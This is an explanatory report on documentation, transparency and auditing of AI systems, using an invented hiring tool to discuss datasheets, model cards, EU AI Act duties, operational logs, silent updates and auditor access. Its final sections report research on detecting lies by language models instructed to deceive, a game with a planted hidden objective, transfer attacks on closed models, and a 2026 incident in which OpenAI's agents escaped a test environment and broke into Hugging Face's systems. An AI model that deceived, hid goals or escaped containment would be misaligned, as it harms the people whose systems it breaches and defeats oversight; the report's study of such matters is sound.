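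A version record also doesn't include the reasons for a change. It may contain the line of code that enters "no gap" for missing dates, but not why the developer chose this over leaving out the people whose dates were missing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends putting such decisions in the datasheet, so that the next user does not have to reconstruct them from a lineage graph, which maps how data passed from one processing step to the next.

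One respondent in the survey by Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky said that some developers retrain their models every day or even every hour. That is too often for anyone to write a careful note about each version, but an automatic test that reports results by group after every retraining would at least catch a fall like the one for B.

### Internal signals, and how developers misread them

Developers can also look inside the system, most simply at the score behind each decision. If most of the 50 qualified people from B whom the tool rejected scored just under 0.60, the position of the cut-off matters a lot. If they scored around 0.20, the scores themselves are badly wrong, and the developer should look again at the data, labels and features. Developers can track each group's errors during training, which can show when a gap opens. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should study this process,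 because developers mostly measure bias after training. They cannot predict which changes to the data would remove it, so they try to fix it by trial and error.

Interpretability tools produce charts of how much each feature contributes to a model's output. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use such tools on a model that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had put four faults into the data. For one, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions spike at 38. Only four of the 11 questioned this. One participant saw the spike, did not know the reason for it and concluded that it "makes sense".

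The 11 participants had 44 chances between them to notice a planted fault and did so 11 times, although the researchers gave credit for any expression of confusion or suspicion. They did better on two general questions about the model's limits. Ten, for example, doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work well today. The researchers reported that participants found an average of 2.5 of the six issues, yet participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

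The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half of them saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not rate it significantly less ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all respondents leaned towards deploying it.

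*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 119 practitioners answered questions about a dataset and a model, with or without interpretability tools. Those with static charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as those with no tool, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem and took more mental effort. The researchers attribute this to people settling for the first plausible answer, which a chart supplies quickly.

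Better-designed charts might help developers, but they may not be enough. Few participants in the 2020 study could accurately describe what the charts showed, and *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that non-experts who saw displays that were easier to understand perceived more bias in a model and trusted it less. But in exploratory analyses of the 2024 experiment, a more accurate understanding of the tools did not stop practitioners from settling for plausible answers. Scepticism was more closely associated with correct answers.

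Many developers already say they are sceptical. Of the 19 people who answered Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky's question about this, none fully trusted the explanations that such tools give, and 63% distrusted them outright. But distrust is easier to express in a survey than to act on when looking at a convincing chart. One safeguard is to check what a chart shows against the data. Counting how many people in the census data were exactly 38 would have exposed the planted fault.

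Developers of systems made of several AI agents need another kind of internal record. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company, each of whom had built at least a prototype in which several language models pass work to one another. The builders wanted step-by-step traces of the messages between agents and a log of which information each agent fetched and why. One wanted to know what information an agent had each time it made a decision, because errors could enter there.

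In a hiring tool of this kind, one agent might summarise each application and another score the summary. If the summariser tended to leave out part-time work, and people in B had done more of it, B would lose out even if the scoring agent gave identical summaries the same score. A developer who tested only the scoring agent would find nothing wrong. Comparing the stored summaries with the original applications would reveal the omission.

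According to one of the builders, developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. Another said that transparency matters for trust in the long run, but early customers first want to see that the system works. The interviews covered a single company, so they can't show how common this is. If developers put off logging, though, they can't later recover the messages that the system didn't store.

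### Building on somebody else's model

Many developers of hiring tools would start from another company's language model and adapt it, either by training it further on their own examples (fine-tuning) or by writing instructions for it. They can keep a datasheet for the data they add and a version record for their own changes. But they usually don't have the original training data, even when the model's weights are public. They can inspect the weights and activations of a public model, but not of one they reach through the other company's servers.

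Tests can make up for some of the missing information. If the adapted tool selects 50% of qualified applicants from B and 70% from A, the gap is real whatever the original data contained. The developer has to run this test on the finished tool. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* warns against relying only on tests of the original model, because bias can emerge in fine-tuning and use. It recommends limiting deployment when the documentation is inadequate or the tests show systematic gaps. The developer should also repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, since the results can change even if the developer's own code does not.

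A developer can't learn from tests whom the original training data left out, or how people labelled it. A test reveals a weakness only for the kinds of applicant it includes. If it includes nobody with a foreign degree, the developer won't learn that the training data included hardly any such people. The training data may also have contained some of the test cases, especially public ones, which would make the results look better than they would for new applicants. Developers can reduce this risk by writing new test cases and keeping them private, but without searching the original data, they can't check whether it contained the public ones.

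The second developer cannot fill in the missing datasheet either. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapted the datasheet questions for experts who document other people's translation data, and expected that these experts would rarely know enough to answer questions about collection and preprocessing. The supplier's model card may give some of the answers if the supplier chose to include them.

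### Does documentation change what developers do?

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while planning a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops. The photographs in the dataset were mostly of white people and men. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet that included a note about this imbalance. Seven of those 11 raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without a datasheet.

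The result is encouraging but weak. If datasheets had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five. The difference was smaller for biased training data. Five engineers with a datasheet raised that problem unprompted, compared with four without one. One engineer who received the datasheet did not read it, and mentioned no ethical problem even when asked directly.

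Boyd had too little data to compare what the two groups then decided to do. In the interviews, most engineers considered ways to reduce the bias, most often changing the mix of people in the photographs. But they disagreed about the right mix, which a datasheet could not settle. Some wanted it to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and two wanted whatever mix would make the system about equally accurate for everyone.

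Developers also need a reason to write these documents and act on them. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites studies that found that model cards and datasheets are often inconsistent and incomplete, and that organisations give people little incentive to produce them. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness at least a lot of priority, and 36% said it gave fairness none.

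## What operators need before and during use

The employer in the hiring example is buying a tool it did not build, so it sees the developer's test results and version records only if the developer shares them. It also needs information that isn't in the developer's files, about its own applicants and what its recruiters do with the tool's decisions.

### What to read before buying

Model cards are the usual starting point. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019 and wanted them to report results separately for different groups. The table compares two invented cards for version 1.1 of the hiring tool.

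| Entry | A thin card | A useful card |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Ranks job applicants | First sift of applicants for office jobs |
| Tested on | A large and varied set of applicants | 1,200 applicants for office jobs, 1,000 from group A and 200 from group B |
| Results | Selects 67% of qualified applicants | At a cut-off of 0.60, selects 70% of the 500 qualified applicants from A and 50% of the 100 from B |
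| Known limits | Results may vary | Learned only from people whom three employers had hired; nobody has tested it on warehouse jobs |

Even if everything on the thin card were true, an employer that read only that card would not learn that the tool rejects half of the qualified applicants from B, and might use it to hire warehouse staff.

EU law has its own version of the card, called instructions for use, which will become compulsory for new hiring tools in December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists the minimum contents, including the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, foreseeable risks to people's rights, and measures for human oversight. The developer has to give performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", which the article does not define. A developer would struggle to argue that group results are inappropriate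 for a tool that sorts job applicants, but an employer that wants them would be safer requiring them in the contract.

### How complete the documents are

In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Card writers filled in the training section most often and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often, though evaluation and limitations are among the things a buyer most needs to know about. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and downloads of those models tended to rise afterwards, so developers may benefit from writing detailed cards.

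Many of the models on Hugging Face come from individuals and small teams, but newer studies of larger developers also find gaps in documentation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models from 13 organisations against 21 questions based on the AI Act. The average was 26.9 points out of 42, or 64%. Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers designed with the Act in mind, scored highest, with 38. The total doesn't show which answers were missing, so a buyer interested in bias would have to look at the individual questions.

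The best-known measure of what AI companies disclose is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), which covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build their products. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company publishes a log of changes to its model. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. In October 2026, *What Carries Forward?* (2026) used 24 of the 2025 indicators to study what companies disclose about the first stage of training.

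The fall of 17 points overstates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that the team made several indicators harder to meet and added new ones. The team also scored four companies for the first time, giving them 32, 26, 14 and 14 points. The other nine averaged about 49. But seven of those nine scored lower than in 2024, Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37, and some companies stopped publishing facts they had published before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

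Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better on the Index than the rest, and IBM scored 95. This may be because business customers ask more questions, but only four companies were in this group. The Index counts only public information, so a customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement.

According to Wan and colleagues, no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the data used to test the model, so a buyer can't tell how far such overlap has inflated the published results.

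### A trial on local data

Even a complete and accurate card describes the people in the developer's test, who may differ from the people the operator deals with. US hospitals learned this from a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of patient-record software, built the model and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would achieve 0.5.

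In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. The AUC was 0.63. At the cut-off they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. About one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had reworked the model. The new version relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and Epic recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

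Michigan found this out with its own records and the model's scores, and the hiring employer could do the same. It would take past applications for the kind of job it is filling and ask experienced staff to judge who was qualified, without seeing the tool's scores. Then it would run the same applications through the version it plans to buy, at the cut-off it would use, and compare the results for each group. If the employer is one of the three whose records the developer used for training, it should use applications from after 2023, because earlier ones may have been in the training data.

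Like the developer's tests, the trial needs enough people from each group. Suppose it includes 30 qualified applicants from B and the tool selects 12 of them, or 40%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 58%, so the tool's true selection rate here could still match the 50% on the useful card. The employer would need roughly 100 qualified applicants from B to reduce the margin to about 10 points either way. A small firm may not see that many in years, so it would have to pool its results with those of the tool's other customers.

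Old applications can also be out of date. An employer could instead run the tool on new applicants for a few months, recording its decisions without acting on them. This takes longer, but it tests the tool on current applicants and shows whether the tool can read the employer's forms.

### What a score means and who sets the cut-off

Recruiters using the tool will see scores such as 0.60 and will need to know how to read them. Even a calibrated score estimates only the chance of the outcome that the developer's label recorded. In the invented datasheet, that outcome was a high rating from a line manager after one year. A calibrated score of 0.60 would therefore mean that about 60% of similar people hired by the three employers got a high rating, not that the applicant has a 60% chance of being able to do the job. Some tools' scores aren't probabilities and only rank applicants.

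The employer also needs to know who chose the cut-off, whether it can change it, and how a change would affect each group. Suppose that at a cut-off of 0.50 the tool would select 500 people from A, 400 of them qualified, and 80 from B, 68 of them qualified. The true positive rates would rise from 70% to 80% for A and from 50% to 68% for B, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 12. The employer would have 580 people to interview instead of 456, and 56 of the extra 124 would be unqualified. The employer pays for the interviews, so it should decide whether the change is worth it. It can't do that if the developer has fixed the cut-off at 0.60 and reports results only for that cut-off.

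### Records of use, and why they matter more than weights

An operator seldom needs a model's weights. The employer's staff could not work out from them how many qualified people from B the tool turned away last spring, because that depends on who applied. An operator does need the weights if it runs the model on its own computers, which also assures it that nobody else can change them. It also needs them if it wants to retrain the model, but retraining is a developer's work.

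To find out how the tool is working, the employer needs operational records.

| Record | Question it helps to answer | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The application as the tool received it | Did the import lose or garble anything? | Whoever runs the tool |
| Score, cut-off and decision | How often does the tool select each group? | Whoever runs the tool |
| Version and settings | Did the results change after an update? | Whoever runs the tool |
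| What the recruiter did, and why | Do people correct the tool's errors or add their own? | Employer |
| Interview results and later performance | Were the selected people qualified? | Employer |
| The applicant's group | Do any of these answers differ by group? | Employer, if it asks |

If the tool runs on the developer's servers, the developer holds the first three records and the employer holds the last three, so neither can calculate a true positive rate alone. Before signing a contract, the employer should make sure it can export the developer's part of the records, with a reference number that matches each entry to an applicant. Asking for people's ethnicity or health also raises legal questions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the July 2026 changes widened the legal basis for using sensitive data to look for bias but did not require anyone to look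 for it.

Recruiters' actions can change the result substantially. The tool selected 400 people from A and 56 from B. Suppose recruiters then invited 350 of those from A and 42 of those from B to an interview. The selection rates in the tool's own log are 40% and 28%, an impact ratio of 0.70. But 35% of all applicants from A and 21% of those from B got an interview, a ratio of 0.60. The developer would not see the second ratio, and neither would the employer if the log stopped at the tool's decision.

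*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes a similar criticism of current practice. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough to comply with the AI Act, because many serious failures come from the way people delegate to a system and oversee it. That is a demanding reading of the law. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. It specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must include who verified each result. The developer of a hiring tool has to work out which events are relevant.

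The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If an employer first rated people after a year, as employers did in the datasheet, but deleted its logs after six months, it would have no scores to compare with the ratings. A longer period seems better suited to a hiring tool's purpose, although data protection law may limit how long the employer can keep records about people it rejected. The requirement covers only logs "under their control", which is another reason to settle in the contract who holds them.

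### Notice of updates

If an employer tests version 1.0 and then unknowingly receives version 1.1, it can no longer rely on its test. In the invented version record, that update cut the true positive rate for B from 60% to 50%. For tools built on a hosted language model, such changes can also come from the company that supplies the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent updates" for changes that materially affect a system's behaviour without public disclosure. A supplier can make such changes without altering the model's weights, by changing the standing instructions to the model, the filters on its outputs, or the rules that route some requests to a different model.

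The researchers scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on what they disclose about changes after release. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. All nine gave their models dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented a way for customers to stay on one version. An alias is a name that points to whichever version the supplier currently prefers. Only two companies published a central list of which version each alias pointed to. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" stayed the same from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. DeepSeek recorded at least one of these upgrades in its change log.

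Seven of the nine companies published figures from safety tests, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the test report. One person did the scoring using public documents and ordinary access, and a co-author then checked the evidence. Large customers may get better information privately, so the scores show what a small firm can count on.

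Staying on one version helps, but filters or routing can still change. To protect itself further, the employer can run a fixed set of old or invented applications through the tool every month. If the decisions change, something in the system has probably changed. Some tools give slightly different answers to the same input, so the employer should first run the set several times in a row to see how much variation is normal.

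The employer should also check that its contract allows such tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that either restricted benchmarking or banned competitive uses in a way that might discourage outside evaluation.

### Reporting faults

Recruiters will notice some faults before they appear in any statistics. A recruiter might see, for example, that the tool treats every period of part-time work as a gap in employment. To get this fixed, the employer needs a named contact at the developer and a record of the application, its score and the version of the tool that produced it. The employer also needs the developer to promise to pass on faults that other customers report, since a fault that affects five applicants at one firm may affect thousands across all the developer's customers.

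The AI Act covers part of this. The instructions for use must include the developer's contact details, and Article 26 requires operators to monitor the system. If an operator has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the developer or distributor and the regulator without undue delay, and stop using the system. The employer therefore needs a way to screen applicants without the tool, and enough recruiters to do it.

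If the fault lies in a general-purpose model underneath the tool, the employer has no direct route to the company that made the model, but the tool's developer has one for some problems. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened in July, lets firms that build on such a model complain that its supplier has broken the Act's rules, for instance by withholding required documentation. It doesn't cover ordinary faults, and complainants have to identify themselves.

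### When the EU duties begin, and whom they leave out

None of the duties on high-risk systems described above applies yet. The European Union's July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that buys a hiring tool in 2026 and keeps it unchanged may therefore never have a legal right to instructions for use.

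An update could bring an old tool within the rules, but it isn't yet clear how large the change has to be. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on how firms along the supply chain share responsibility.

If an operator becomes a provider under Article 25, the original developer owes it the information and help set out in the July amendments. According to the European Commission's text, this includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. But the original developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception could easily apply to the employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. If the chatbot's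 terms rule out such uses, the employer would have a developer's duties but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

Developers who build a hiring tool on someone else's general-purpose model have a separate right to information. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the supplier must give them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, the formats it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't include test results, either overall or by group. The supplier must record its evaluation results in a separate file, which it gives to regulators on request.

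Suppliers of free and open-source models do not have to produce either document unless the Act classes the model as posing a systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 also does not require suppliers to give anything directly to the employer, which has to rely on what the tool's developer learned from the supplier and chose to pass on or was required to.

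## The access, data and computing that auditors need

An auditor has to reach a verdict on a particular hiring tool, whereas an employer that can't find out enough about the tool can buy a different one. The auditor usually sees only what the developer and the employer agree to show, so debates about auditing have mostly been about access to the model. Auditors also need data, in the form of enough test cases of the right kind, and the computing power to use it. For some questions, data and computing power matter more than access to the inside of the model.

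### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that sending inputs and reading outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. One problem is the number of possible inputs. Suppose an application to the hiring tool has 200 yes-or-no entries, and the auditor wants to know which changes would turn a particular rejection into an invitation. Trying each change on its own takes 200 queries, and trying every pair takes another 19,900. For larger combinations, the auditor has to guess which ones are worth trying, so the findings depend partly on those guesses.

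With black-box access, an auditor also can't study the parts of a system separately. If the hiring tool discards every application that lacks a scanned certificate before the model scores it, the auditor sees only "reject" and can't tell whether the filter or the model caused the rejection.

A system can also pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while relying on biased reasoning that the tests don't detect. A developer who knows the test in advance can correct the system's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model for its reasons doesn't solve this, because its explanations tend not to match how it reached its decisions.

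An auditor with white-box access can search for failures much more efficiently by using gradients to find the most promising changes to an input. This method is harder to apply to text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, but researchers have found ways around this. In some of the most effective attacks on closed models, researchers used gradients from an open model to find inputs that made it fail, then tried those inputs on the closed model.

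White-box access also lets an auditor examine what a model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only look for examples of this. If a separate classifier can't predict from the model's activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't tailor its answers than a failure to find examples. A classifier that succeeds doesn't show that the chatbot does tailor them, because a model may represent someone's politics, or an applicant's group, without using the information. Auditors can also train the model a little further to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back, though this matters more when checking for dangerous knowledge than when auditing a hiring tool.

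An auditor also needs outside-the-box access to learn why the developer built the model as it did. If the auditor learns that the people who rated the training examples came from a narrow group, it knows which biases to look for. If it can see that the developer has already compared results for men and women, it can spend its time on something else. Casper and colleagues also cite audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked.

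Both sides have a stake in this argument. Three of the paper's 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from better access. While lobbying the European Union over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave testing inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

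Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum, but don't claim that it is always enough. They consider it the minimum because it provides concrete evidence of how the particular system behaves, whatever kind of model it uses. Auditors can also repeat the queries easily, and the developer reveals less than it would with deeper access. The two papers therefore agree that an auditor should at least be able to query the system, but when auditors need more than that remains an open question.

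### Varying access, queries and computing together

Sarah Cen later helped study that question experimentally. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied the probe's depth of access to a model, its number of queries and its size.

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the score behind the answer or, for language models, a summary of the probabilities of the words in it. Higher levels added the activations of the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times. If a probe with little access and many queries did as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor could make up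 for less access with more queries, or the reverse.

| | Estimating a fairness gap | Spotting substituted answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Queries the probe could use | 4–100 for each gap it estimated | 1–1,400 for each classifier | 100–3,000 for each language model |
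| Size of the probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | More queries and a larger probe | More access | Access to one hidden layer |

### Estimating a fairness gap

In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate how far apart a model's average predictions were for two groups. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the difference between the groups' selection rates, which is 12 percentage points in the hiring example. The researchers trained the classifiers on artificial data, rewarding some for treating the groups differently and penalising others for it, so that the gap varied widely.

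Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Using a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to more of the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the auditor mainly needs enough answers. With 50 applications from each group, the 95% margin of error on the hiring tool's 12-point gap would be about 18 points either way, so the auditor couldn't rule out that there was no gap. With 1,000 applications from each group, the margin would be about 4 points.

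The result on probe size is less useful to a real auditor. The probe had to learn to calculate the gap from a batch of answers, whereas an auditor can subtract one average from the other in a spreadsheet. The classifiers were also much simpler than most systems that need an audit. Each took five inputs, including the person's group, while a job application can run to several pages.

An auditor can also measure a gap without learning its cause. If the hiring tool's selection rates differ by 12 points, the cause could be the managers' ratings, the applicants missing from the training data or the feature for gaps in employment. The experiment did not test what an auditor would need to find out which.

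### Spotting substituted answers

A dishonest developer could interfere with the test itself. If an auditor asked for the tool's decision on a qualified applicant from group B, the developer could run a similar applicant from group A through the tool and report that decision instead. The second task tested whether the probe could detect such substitutions. The classifiers again had five inputs and artificial data. The researchers substituted the nearest input to which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

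The probe's success was measured by its AUROC (called the AUC in the sepsis example), which here is the chance that the probe rates a random substituted answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. When the probe had access only to the model's predictions, its AUROC was about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or how many queries it had.

Access to internals raised it. Averaged across query counts and probe sizes, the score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the layer nearest the input added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. With everything visible, the average was still only about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

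Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer nearest the input holds information about the input that later layers have lost. They also think a developer would find it harder to fake many layers of activations than to flip an answer. In their experiment, though, the developer passed on real activations from the wrong input and never tried to invent any.

The study's design also partly explains why predictions alone failed. The probe evaluated one answer at a time, and the researchers had picked substitutes that produced plausible answers. A real auditor could compare many answers from the same model, for example by submitting almost identical applications and looking for inconsistent decisions. This might catch a careless developer even without access to the model's internals, but it can't be relied on to catch a careful one.

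### Detecting lies

The third task used four real language models, one each from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Some replies in the data came from models instructed to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by an average of 0.13. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. More data could not fully make up for the missing layer. With 3,000 examples and no hidden layer, the average AUROC was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 reached with 100 examples and one layer. With 3,000 examples and one layer, it was 0.98.

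The models behind these averages differed widely. The AUROC from the text of the reply alone was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which deeper layers kept helping and more data could make up for having no access to hidden layers. A regulator that worked out the necessary access from one model could therefore get it wrong for another.

The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing in one of the new settings, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. More training data often made these results slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may have learned features specific to one type of lie, perhaps including traces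 of the instruction to deceive.

This is a serious limitation for an auditor. If a hiring tool built on a language model gave a false reason for rejecting someone, nobody would have told it to lie, so a detector trained on instructed lies might well miss it. A detector's high score on the kinds of lies it was trained on is weak evidence that it can catch other kinds.

### Weights, training data and time

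On this evidence, an auditor who wants to measure a gap between groups should ask for more queries before asking for internals, and one who suspects deception should ask for internals first. But Goyal and colleagues tested only part of the case against black-box audits. Their highest level of access let them probe the model's activations, but not see its weights, use gradients, train it further or read its training data. By Casper and colleagues' definitions, this is still a form of grey-box access. The experiments provide no evidence about outside-the-box access.

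In an auditing game published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a language model and asked teams to find it. Teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send queries did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but the successful teams had both weights and training data, so the result doesn't show which kind of access mattered. The game also involved only a handful of teams and one model. Goyal and colleagues cite another comparison, by Avi Parrack and colleagues, in which white-box detectors of deception were only slightly better than black-box ones.

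Auditors also need enough time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the time an evaluator has as separate from access to the model and information about it. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with more time can write tests for the particular model and repeat the ones that went wrong, which reduces both false alarms and missed faults.

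An investigation at OpenAI in 2026 was restricted in all three ways. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices carrying out the only outside investigation. They could look into seven questions agreed in advance but could not query the main model involved, so in that respect they had less access than an ordinary black-box auditor.

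### Objections to deeper access

Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets, a reasonable concern even when access is limited. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators could use output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and that someone who evaluates several companies might accidentally carry know-how from one to another. But restricting auditors to black-box access doesn't remove the risk, because any customer who can query the model could also copy its abilities or extract some of its training data.

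Casper and colleagues propose keeping the weights on the developer's servers and letting auditors run white-box tests through an interface that returns results but doesn't allow copying. Such an interface is difficult to design because a small subset of the weights may be harmless to release, while other numbers that look innocuous could allow someone to reconstruct the model. The developer therefore needs a way to object to particular requests and have someone settle the dispute. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements, which financial auditors already sign, would cover what auditors remember. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

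Audits can also put applicants' privacy at risk, because training data and operational records contain their personal details. Casper and colleagues describe a method that could help. The auditor writes and debugs its tests on mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real data. If the developer returns only totals for each group, the auditor never has to read anyone's application. But even a total can reveal facts about a person if the group is very small. The developer could withhold figures for groups of fewer than, say, 10 people, but that would hide some of the combinations of traits for which bias is hardest to detect.

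Attackers can also target evaluators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, permission to open only what the task requires, and a record of every file an evaluator opens. Setting these up takes staff time, which a small developer may not have.

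Deeper access can also make an auditor less independent. Someone who works for months in a company's offices, on its laptops and with its permission, may hesitate to criticise it. The company may also choose the auditors and decide what they can publish. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from a few evaluators who have a lot of access and work inside the company to a large number of outside auditors who see less but are more independent.

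### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two AI companies recently began giving outside evaluators access on agreed terms. These arrangements focus much more on safety, such as whether models deceive people or escape control, than on bias. They are still useful examples of how a company can grant deep access and what it is likely to withhold.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company.

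Under the terms quoted in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Sizov, 2026), six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

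Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a company can still withhold. The report examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, not just the narrow categories in the announcement. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

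Readers of the report therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerned, but they can't check METR's reasoning from it. This matters because METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publication rights of this kind prevent a company from passing off a censored report as complete, but they don't let outsiders reach their own verdict.

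OpenAI announced narrower arrangements in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and describes a secure on-site environment, a procedure for disputes and rules on conflicts of interest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its own pilot.

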